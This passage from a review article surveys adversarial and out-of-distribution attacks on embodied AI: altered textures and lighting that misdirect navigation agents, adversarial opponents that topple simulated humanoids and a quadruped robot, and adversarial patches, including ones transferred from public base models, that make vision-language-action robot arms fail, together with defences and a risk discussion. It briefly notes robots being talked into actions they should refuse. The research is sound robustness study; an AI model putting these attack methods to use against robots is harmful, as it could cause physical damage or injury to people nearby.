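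One defence let the classifier reject any picture whose features were far from those of every known object, so that iCub could ask its teacher for help. This improved accuracy under attack in most tests. Larger changes to a picture defeated the defence because they gave the picture features typical of the wrong object. A stricter rejection rule also rejected more unaltered pictures.

All the attacks were on stored pictures, so iCub could not turn the object over or look again. The experiment shows that putting a network into a robot does not remove its weakness, which Bongard would accept, but it does not test whether movement would have helped.

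### Questions about a house

In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020), each agent started at some point in a simulated house, received a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?", walked to the object and answered. The attack identified the three recent views that had most influenced the agent's answer, then altered the surfaces of the objects in them, such as a sofa or a laptop near the chessboard. Like the attack behind the 3D-printed turtle, it averaged over several viewing positions. It could change pixel values in the agent's view by up to 32/255.

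The table gives the share of questions the main agent answered correctly. The middle column shows results under the better of two older attacks, which ignored the agent's path.

| Steps from start to target | No attack | Older attack | Attack using the agent's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.23% | 16.07% | 6.17% |
| 30 | 44.19% | 15.34% | 4.26% |
| 50 | 39.94% | 13.11% | 3.42% |

In a related task, an agent had to recognise a partly hidden object, and its accuracy fell from 89.91% to 18.32% under attack. Another attack altered objects to make the agent stop too early. On the longest routes, the agent normally covered about a third of the distance to its target, but under attack it covered about 2%.

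Taking a different path gave the agent little protection. When it started somewhere else in the altered house, often in another room, it answered 8.19% of the ten-step questions correctly, compared with 6.05% from the original starting point and 51.42% without an attack. These figures come from a renderer that lets an attacker compute gradients. The same altered surfaces did less damage with the simulator's own renderer, but the damage was still considerable.

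Adversarial training helped the agent more than any aspect of its movement did. An agent trained on altered houses answered 23.56% of questions correctly under a new attack, compared with 5.67% for the original agent and 8.49% for one trained on random noise.

The researchers also compared changes to surface texture with changes to shape, at the same budget. The agent's accuracy was 4.26% with altered textures and 27.14% with altered shapes. People showed the opposite pattern, correctly naming 83.3% of objects with altered textures but only 32.7% of those with altered shapes. Although people named an object in a still picture while the agent had to navigate and answer a question, the result counts against the idea that moving among objects is enough to make a learner rely on their shape, as people do. Ordinary image networks also rely more on texture than on shape.

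### Damaged pictures and broken motors

The things that harm image recognition do not always harm navigation. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) gave simulated agents damaged camera images, an out-of-distribution test. The agents had trained by reinforcement learning over tens or hundreds of millions of frames. In one task, they had to reach a given point, with a sensor that reported their position and heading. In the other, they had to find a kind of object, such as a television, without that sensor.

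The table shows the agents' success rates alongside the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs damaged in the same way. ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier with the same design as the agents' visual component.

| Damage to the picture | Image recognition | Reach a point | Reach a point, with depth sensor | Find an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | 98.82% | 98.54% | 31.05% |
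| Speckle noise | 7.79% | 67.42% | 98.73% | 9.04% |
| Out of focus | 9.39% | 75.89% | 99.09% | 5.02% |
| Motion blur | 10.11% | 95.72% | 99.36% | 10.59% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 19.73% | 33.58% | 98.91% | 6.76% |
| Low light | 35.76% | 94.36% | 99.45% | 10.78% |
| Narrower view | 45.44% | 42.49% | 89.08% | 9.77% |
| Cracked lens | 57.71% | 82.07% | 95.72% | 7.21% |

Motion blur ruined image recognition but hardly affected an agent walking to a point. Dirt on the lens harmed the agent far more than blur. An engineer who chose a vision network by its scores on damaged photographs could therefore prepare a robot for the wrong problems.

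The high scores for reaching a point do not show that acting makes vision robust, because that agent always knew where its target was and needed its camera mainly to get around obstacles. When the agent had to recognise something, every kind of damage cut its success by about two thirds or more. Most of the remaining robustness comes from the depth sensor, whose readings the researchers left undamaged.

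Agents acting in a closed loop could recover from some mistakes but not others. Those given damaged images bumped into things more often, yet many still arrived. Those looking for an object also stopped at the wrong moment, which they could not undo. When the simulator stopped the agent as soon as it was close enough, its success rate rose by 7 points under normal conditions and by 14 points when its camera was out of focus and its movements drifted to one side.

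One test disabled either the agent's left turn or its right turn. The agent turned 30 degrees at a time, so it could replace one missing turn with eleven turns the other way, and it had 300 steps to reach its target. Success still fell from 98.82% to 20.56%. The agent could have seen that its command did nothing, but its training had given it no incentive to try another. By contrast, the controller with 18 seconds of memory, which started stepping when its wheels locked, had trained on many different bodies.

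Further practice in the damaged conditions helped if the agent still received rewards. After about 166,000 steps, the success rate with a dirty lens rose from 33.58% to 91.81%. Without rewards, agents that practised working out how far a picture had been rotated improved in some conditions, but agents that practised guessing which of their own actions had led from one view to another got worse in all of them. The second result is evidence against the view that having a body helps because a system can learn from the results of its own actions, although it concerns only one training method.

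### Switching the lights

More recent attacks target agents that follow natural-language instructions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, changed only the brightness of a single light that lit the whole simulated house. They first searched for a constant brightness that made the agent go off course. They then also switched the light on and off, choosing at each step whichever setting would turn the agent further from its target.

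The attacks targeted two related agents, SPOC and FLaRe. SPOC learned by imitating recorded shortest routes, and FLaRe is SPOC after further training by reinforcement learning. They therefore allow a rough comparison between an agent that learned only by watching and one that also learned by acting. The table gives attack success rates, counting only episodes that the agent completed in normal light. The random brightness column is an out-of-distribution test, and the other two are adversarial.

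| Task | Agent | Random brightness | Chosen brightness | Chosen brightness with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | SPOC | 23.23% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| Find an object | FLaRe | 12.20% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| Fetch an object | SPOC | 75.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch an object | FLaRe | 17.27% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
| Visit every room | SPOC | 23.75% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| Visit every room | FLaRe | 15.08% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

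The percentages for finding an object are consistent with SPOC succeeding in 106 of 200 episodes under normal light, and in only 4 of those 106 under the full attack. For FLaRe, they are consistent with 165 successes under normal light, 78 of which were still successes under the full attack.

FLaRe coped better than SPOC with random brightness in all three tasks. When the attacker chose a constant brightness, FLaRe kept a clear lead in finding and fetching objects, but when the attacker switched brightness, it kept a clear lead only in finding them. SPOC's fetching figures are all exact eighths, so they probably rest on few episodes. In visiting rooms, both attacks harmed FLaRe slightly more than SPOC. Learning by acting may thus have helped more with unfamiliar light than with light chosen to do harm. But FLaRe had more training than SPOC as well as a different kind, so the comparison can't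 show which of the two mattered.

Some of the attack's success may come from trying repeatedly, since the search stops as soon as one brightness makes the agent fail. If a random brightness makes SPOC fail 23% of the time and the tries were independent, SPOC would fail at least once in four tries about 65% of the time, which is more often than it failed under the search for a constant brightness. The tries are probably not independent, because they all use the same route, but a baseline with the same number of random tries would have been fairer.

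The switching results are the best evidence in these experiments that feedback lets an agent recover. When SPOC was finding objects, allowing one switch per episode raised the attack success rate only slightly, from 60.38% to 63.21%, and allowing three raised it to 65.09%. With no limit, it reached 96.23%. SPOC apparently recovered from a few disruptions but not from a long series of them.

Li and colleagues argue that an agent can often correct early errors but usually not late ones. Their search therefore gives more weight to the agent's distance from its target late in the episode. As they expected, this raised attack success in most of their tests, but only by about 3 to 5 points.

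### Haze over the camera

*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) altered the agent's camera pictures directly, adding a smooth pattern that resembles haze or dust on the lens. For each instruction, a search that used no gradients tried up to 20 rounds of ten patterns and kept changes that sent the agent off course or brought it closer to choosing a wrong move. The same pattern covered every picture along the route.

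The agents followed written directions through scans of real buildings. HAMT is a network built for this task, while MapGPT passes the pictures and directions to a general-purpose model with no special training in navigation. In the table, path-weighted success gives full credit for reaching the goal by the shortest route, less for a detour and none for failure.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Path-weighted success, before and after | Average distance from goal at the end, before and after |
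|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | 49.70% | 57.69% → 29.35% | 3.94 m → 6.05 m |
| MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | 65.96% | 61.12% → 18.00% | 3.82 m → 6.17 m |
| MapGPT with GPT-4V | 87.30% | 39.91% → 4.71% | 5.35 m → 7.39 m |

On a smaller set of instructions, the full attack succeeded 47.87% of the time, about twice as often as a random search without feedback from the agent's behaviour (23.40%).

Here fixed patterns made the agents fail on between half and nearly nine tenths of the routes they had completed before, although the monkey experiments suggested that a fixed pattern might average out over many views. But the search had chosen each pattern for its particular route.

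HAMT, the agent trained for navigation, resisted the haze better than MapGPT did. But blacking out part of the picture defeated HAMT more often, 38.74% of the time compared with 17.78% and 27.40% for the two versions of MapGPT. Because the ranking depends on the attack, these results are weak evidence on whether training in navigation makes a system robust in general. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its result may not hold for newer models.

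### Opponents that win by falling over

In all of these experiments the attacker altered the surroundings or the pictures. In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker could only move a body of its own. The agents were simulated humanoids playing two-player games, such as a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Each agent sensed the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, but had no camera.

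The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers froze a victim's weights and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent could observe what the victim did but had no access to its weights.

In the running game, an ordinary blocker won 47% of the time and an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo, where falling over means losing, one attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and in 88% of games one victim fell while trying to tackle it. Two other victims resisted better.

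Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in sumo and the running game, though they won up to half in the penalty shootout. So in those first two games, out-of-distribution behavior alone doesn't explain why the victims lost to adversarial opponents.

To find out how the attacking blocker won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the attacker, but an ordinary blocker's share of wins against it rose from 47% to 78%. Knowing where the opponent is helps the runner in normal play, but it also lets the attacker make the runner fall. Gleave and colleagues compare this to the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described in image classifiers.

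These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training with a body protects a system. The runner had learned by acting for hundreds of millions of steps, sensed its own joints and got feedback on every movement. A defender of the claim could reply, as Bongard and his critics would, that the runner's body never changed and that nothing was at stake for it. But then the claim would not cover most of the robots that exist today.

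Attackers did worse against four-legged victims in sumo. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim receiving fewer numbers about its opponent, 15 instead of 24, which fits the earlier argument that more inputs give an attacker more to manipulate. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's wins from almost nine games in ten to about one in ten. When the runner practised only against the attacker, it lost its skill against an ordinary blocker. When it practised against both, the ordinary blocker still won about nine percentage points more often than before. New attackers trained against each retrained runner won at least as often as the first attacker had, but they had to lie on the ground and trip the runner. This is arguably progress, because a body on the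 ground is a real obstacle, whereas the original runner fell because of what it sensed.

### Toppling a walking robot

Engineers can find a walking robot's weaknesses by training an opponent for it. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The opponent was a second network, trained by reinforcement learning to make the robot fall or hit the ground with its body. It could give the controller wrong estimates of the robot's tilt, send it bad steering commands and, in simulation, push the robot.

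The researchers kept these disturbances within a range that a robot might meet in the field. They also penalised abrupt changes, because an attacker limited only by range tended to switch between extremes, while real sensor errors drift more smoothly. Their main target was a controller used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments. Its designers had built it to withstand noise and pushes, yet a sequence of small disturbances could destabilise it even on flat ground. The researchers also tested the attack on a real robot, without the pushes.

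In this case, the feedback loop helped the attacker. One slightly wrong tilt reading does little harm, because the robot corrects its stance on the next step. But the attacker chose each disturbance based on the robot's current state, so it could add the next error before the robot had recovered from the last.

To repair the controller, the researchers continued its training, with some simulated robots facing random disturbances as before and the rest facing the attacker. This made the controller more resistant, but they warn that exposing too many of the robots to attacks makes it overcautious, so it walks worse in normal conditions.

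The researchers showed the limits of retraining with a simpler controller that could not see the ground. The robot walked forward at 0.4 metres a second, and the attacker could push with up to 100 newtons in each direction, roughly the weight of a 10 kg load, but at first only towards one side. The attacker made the robot fall, and the researchers retrained the controller against it. They then trained a new attacker that could push to both sides, and the robot fell again, mostly from pushes towards the side the first attacker could not use. The researchers had left that gap on purpose, so the second fall was not a surprise. Engineers who retrain a real robot would not know where the remaining gaps are until they trained another attacker to find them.

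## Attacks on robots run by large pretrained models

The agents in those experiments mostly ran networks trained for a single job. Newer robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Most of these models are first trained without a body, and developers later train them to control a robot. Researchers can therefore find a weakness in the original model and check whether it remains after the robot training.

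### From describing pictures to moving an arm

A vision-language model is trained on a very large collection of pictures and text to answer questions about images. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2026, describes one common way to turn such a model into a robot controller. Developers take the words and word fragments that the model uses least and make each one stand for a small movement. They then record people steering a robot by remote control, and train the model to reproduce those movements from the camera picture and the instruction.

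OpenVLA, the open model that most of the attacks below target, repeats these steps until the task is done:

1. A visual encoder turns each small square of the camera picture into a list of numbers.
2. A language model reads these lists together with the instruction.
3. It outputs seven values. Three move the robot's hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper.
4. The arm carries out the movement and the camera takes a new picture.

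Each movement value is one of 256 steps. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (ICCV 2025) that neighbouring steps differ by only about 0.007. An attack that shifts the output by one step hardly changes what the arm does. Unlike an image classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, a robot can be slightly off and still pick up the can. An attacker therefore has to push the arm a long way off course, or keep pushing it.

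Most of these models had no body in training, because they learned from recordings in which a person chose the movements. They do have a body in use, since every movement changes the next picture, but they move to finish the task, not to check what they see. Their bodies neither change nor maintain themselves, so they are the kind of robot that Bongard says misses the point.

### Patches that make an arm fail

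Nearly all the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four sets of ten tasks, and testers usually let the model try each task 50 times. One set, Long, consists of tasks with several steps.

Using full access to the model's weights, Wang and colleagues computed an adversarial patch that pushes OpenVLA's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. They placed the patch where it covered neither the objects nor the robot. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and all of them with their strongest patch. They made the patch using only the version of OpenVLA trained for the Long tasks, but it worked just as well on the versions trained for the other three task sets.

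The paper also reports 100 trials of a patch on a real arm as it grasped, placed and manipulated objects. The patch succeeded in just over 43% of them. The paper calls this figure an attack success rate in one place and a rise in the failure rate in another, so it is hard to tell how much the patch added to the arm's ordinary failures.

In another test, the patch tried to hold one of the seven values at zero. Freezing any one direction of the hand's movement made the arm fail more than 99% of tasks, but freezing one of the rotations made it fail only 67.6%, because many tasks don't need that rotation. So a robot's body can keep some errors from causing failure. But this protection depends on the task, and an attacker who knows the task can target a value it needs.

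Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked with less information, using only the model's encoders to compute a patch that covers about 5% of the picture. The patch changes the visual encoder's description of every square as much as possible and disturbs the match between the picture and the instruction. The table gives success rates averaged over the four sets of tasks.

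| Model | Cameras | No patch | Random-noise patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | One, fixed | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fixed and wrist | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | Fixed and wrist | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The two models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist did better. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view may have helped, but note that the models differ in other ways too. They gave each camera its own patch because they could not work out how one physical patch would look to both cameras at once. A real patch on a table would look different to the wrist camera as the arm moved, so an attacker might find it harder to fool both cameras than it was in these tests.

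### Whether the original model passes on its weakness

The most direct comparison comes from *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked whether an attacker without access to a robot's model could attack it using only the public vision-language model its developers started from. They expected robot training to leave much of the original model's visual processing intact, because robot recordings are few and narrow compared with the pictures and text that model learned from.

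They computed patches on the original model to make its description of each part of the picture as different as possible from the normal one, and to remove whatever evidence its inner layers held for the things named in the instruction, such as "bowl" or "next to". The patch covered 5% of the picture and appeared at random places. The table gives average LIBERO success rates for patches that combined both aims.

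| Robot model | Original model | No patch | Random-noise patch | Patch made on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.75% | 48.98% | 33.20% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.08% | 67.55% | 45.95% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

For OpenVLA and UniVLA, random noise caused more than half of the damage. This was an out-of-distribution effect, which arose partly because the noise sometimes hid something the robot needed to see. The design of the patch accounted for a further 16 points of damage to OpenVLA and 22 to UniVLA. This is good evidence that errors carry over from a disembodied model to a robot.

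The weakness seems to come mostly from the visual encoder. When Pang and colleagues made the patch on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but has a different visual encoder, OpenVLA still succeeded 43.78% of the time. When they made it on PaliGemma, which shares neither, the patch did no more harm than noise. In the iCub experiment, the robot's weakness also lay largely in a network trained on photographs.

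The π0.5 result is harder to interpret. Pang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, robot training changed a large share of π0.5's original weights, so the original model may no longer be a good guide to it. Second, π0.5 produces movements differently, starting from a random movement and refining it over several steps, which might smooth out the effect of a patch.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that smoothing is not the whole explanation. The earlier model π0 also refines its movements in steps, yet a patch computed on its own encoder cut its success rate from 85.4% to 53.9%. π0.5 may therefore be robust only to attackers who lack its weights. But the noise patch lowered its success rate by only two points, compared with about 20 for OpenVLA, so it seems to tolerate a partly hidden view better. Attacking π0.5 through its own weights would help show whether it is robust or merely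 different from the original model.

Robot training might also add weaknesses. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, though they had not designed them to. Xu and colleagues saw the same in theirs and suspect that the visual encoder overfits to the look of the arm, which takes up much of the picture in nearly every training recording. If so, a pattern that looks like an arm could mislead the model about where its own arm is. So far, the only evidence is the resemblance. An experimenter could test the idea by attacking the original model and the robot model with the same budget, each through its own weights, and comparing how far their descriptions of the picture shift.

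### A moved camera and a different starting pose

Robot models also fail in unfamiliar conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the LIBERO tasks into 10,030 variants, each changing one of seven things: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. Under the benchmark's official rule, which *DIVA* (2026) describes, models train only on the standard demonstrations, so the variants test them out of distribution.

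The table shows success rates for some of the models and changes. The last column averages over all the variants. RIPT-VLA had further training by reinforcement learning, so it learned partly from the results of its own actions.

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% | 74.2% | 69.6% |
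| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 10.4% | 38.7% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 55.8% |
| RIPT-VLA | 55.2% | 31.2% | 88.4% | 74.2% | 68.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with varied training data | 92.8% | 30.3% | 94.9% | 77.6% | 79.5% |

RIPT-VLA is the closest thing here to a test of whether having a body during training makes a model more robust. It succeeded 97.5% of the time on the standard tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time. On the changed tasks, RIPT-VLA did slightly worse than OpenVLA-OFT on six of the seven kinds of change and no better on the seventh. Learning from its own actions doesn't seem to have made it more robust. One pair of models can't settle whether this kind of learning helps, particularly as RIPT-VLA may have practised only in the standard conditions, where there was little left to learn.

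Varied data helped much more. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 recordings of successful attempts under changed conditions and trained OpenVLA-OFT further on them. With a moved camera, the resulting model succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a version trained on standard demonstrations from all four sets of tasks. The same automated process produced both the training and the test variants, so although the paper describes the test conditions as unseen, the gain probably shows how well the model handles kinds of change that its trainers expected. Even with the varied data, the success rate from a changed starting pose reached only 30.3%.

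The wrist camera gave the model a view that didn't depend on the fixed camera's position, and it raised success from 10.4% to 56.4% when the fixed camera was moved. The model without a wrist camera did better when the arm started in a different pose, presumably because a new pose changes what the wrist camera sees. With the fixed camera blacked out, three models still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks using the wrist view. A disembodied system could not have had this view, but the benefit comes from having a second camera close to the object, not from any decision to move it there.

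Some of the apparent robustness came from ignoring the input. The models coped well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether. OpenVLA-OFT got much worse only at tasks with several steps. When they changed the goal to another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually continued with the original task. Several models also ignored added clutter but failed when the target object was in a different place, which suggests that they had memorised where to reach. A model that ignores its instructions will withstand any change to their wording, harmful or not, but this isn't a useful kind of robustness.

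Papers from 2026 report better but uneven results. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 first among 14 models on LIBERO-Plus, with a success rate of 84.6%. Background changes and image noise lowered the success rate of the paper's own model by about a percentage point or less, but it succeeded only 9.8% of the time with a moved camera. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports success rates of 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% from a new starting pose. Its model expresses each movement relative to the local situation instead of in fixed room coordinates, so the same grasp needs less relearning when the arm starts elsewhere.

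In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported scores of 96.2% from new starting poses but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. Its model lacked the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several competitors had, yet beat them on starting poses and reworded instructions. More robot experience is therefore neither the only route to robustness nor a reliable one. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* argues that models differ because of how the original pretrained model's signal reaches the part that chooses movements, not because of the pretrained model itself. That is compatible with Pang and colleagues' findings, since a patch interferes with what the model sees, while a new starting pose mainly tests how it acts on what it sees.

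### Defences by training, sensing and movement

Xu and colleagues tried to make OpenVLA harder to fool by adversarially training only its visual encoder. At each step they strengthened the adversarial patch, pasted it onto images from robot recordings, and adjusted the encoder so that its output for the patched image moved closer to the original encoder's output for the clean one. They also penalised changes to the encoder's output for clean images, so that the rest of the model could stay as it was. Every 1,000 steps they restarted the patch from random noise so that the encoder would not learn to resist just one pattern.

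The table gives success rates averaged over the four sets of tasks.

| Condition | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Patch that disrupts the encoder | 0% | 34.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' patch that pushes movements far off | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Wang and colleagues' patch that misdirects the hand | 2.6% | 38.6% |

The defence had few drawbacks and helped against attacks it had not been trained on, but OpenVLA still failed most tasks under every attack. On the Long tasks, it succeeded only 8.8% of the time against the patch that disrupts the encoder. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the researchers computed new patches against the repaired encoder. If they reused the old ones, an adaptive attack would probably lower these success rates.

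*STRONG-VLA* (2026) also works by training, in two stages. The first stage disturbs a share of the recordings, choosing the kind of disturbance at random from a list and widening both the list and the range of severity as training goes on. The second stage uses clean recordings to restore the model's normal skill. The gradual increase resembles the schedules that worked best for robots with varied bodies. But choosing at random from a list is closer to domain randomisation than to adversarial training, so the method probably helps most with the kinds of disturbance on its list.

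Extra sensing is the other defence with some evidence behind it, and that evidence comes mainly from the wrist camera. Wang and colleagues also suggest using the known structure of the arm to work out where each joint must be, then rejecting any image that implies an impossible position. A robot could do this well with proprioception, since its joint sensors report where the arm is and a printed patch can't alter them. If the patches work by imitating parts of an arm, the robot could detect the imitation by comparing the image with its joint readings. This would be an advantage of having a body, though an engineer would have to build the check, and it wouldn't reveal a patch that hid the target object. Pang and colleagues propose comparing the model's view with that of an independent object detector, which might catch such a patch, but they didn't test the idea.

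None of these defences uses the robot's ability to move. An arm with a wrist camera could look at a doubtful object from several sides before reaching for it, much as Wu and colleagues' face-recognition camera did. But that camera had to be trained to choose its views and combine them. A robot trained only to copy recordings of people completing tasks efficiently is unlikely to learn to stop and check, because the recordings contain few examples of it.

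### How a body changes the harm

Physical AI safety researchers usually say that a body makes AI more dangerous. The Physical AI Safety Institute calls embodiment an "AI risk amplifier". A language model without a body has to persuade someone to cause physical harm, whether the harmful goal is its own or that of a malicious person controlling it, while a robot can act directly. In their survey of embodied AI safety, Li and colleagues argue that each new ability, from seeing to planning to acting, gives attackers another target, and that an error in a shared visual encoder spreads to everything built on it. People have also talked language-driven robots into actions that the robots should refuse.

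This doesn't contradict the claim that a body makes a system harder to fool, because how much harm an error does is separate from how easily someone can cause it. Suppose a patch makes a photo-sorting program err in 80% of attempts, and each error costs $1 to fix. The same kind of attack makes a robot err in only 10% of attempts, but each error costs $1,000. The robot is eight times harder to fool, but the expected cost per attempt is $100, compared with $0.80 for the program, or 125 times as much. Bongard could therefore be right about robustness even if the institute is right about risk.

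Some of the institute's reasons do concern how easily an attack succeeds. Robot makers want to run the model on the robot itself, because a slow or broken connection could interrupt a movement. The institute expects this to make the models harder to protect from hacking and tampering than models on a company's servers. Someone who takes a robot apart and copies the weights can compute gradients to create adversarial inputs, and the attacks that made OpenVLA fail every task used the model's own weights. A robot could in principle use a remote model, but in practice robots often run their models on board.

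The institute says today's robot models typically complete 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests. It reasons that makers will have to fix these failures because nobody will buy robots that fail so often. It worries more about robots that do very well in tests and then cause harm somewhere unexpected. OpenVLA-OFT fits that description in simulation, where it completed 97% of the standard tasks but only about a third of them with an adversarial patch in view.

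The benchmarks measure how often a robot fails, which is a poor guide to harm. LIBERO scores an arm that freezes the same as one that smashes a plate. Wang and colleagues also measured how far a patch pushed the arm's movement from the correct one, as a share of the largest possible deviation. Two of their attacks on the same direction of movement each made OpenVLA fail 99.8% of tasks, but one produced 14.1% of the largest possible deviation and the other 21.0%. On the real arm, they saw erratic movements that they considered dangerous to people nearby. Deviation doesn't measure harm directly either, because a small deviation near someone's hand may do more harm than a large one in empty space. A test of harm would have to record how hard the arm moved and what it hit.
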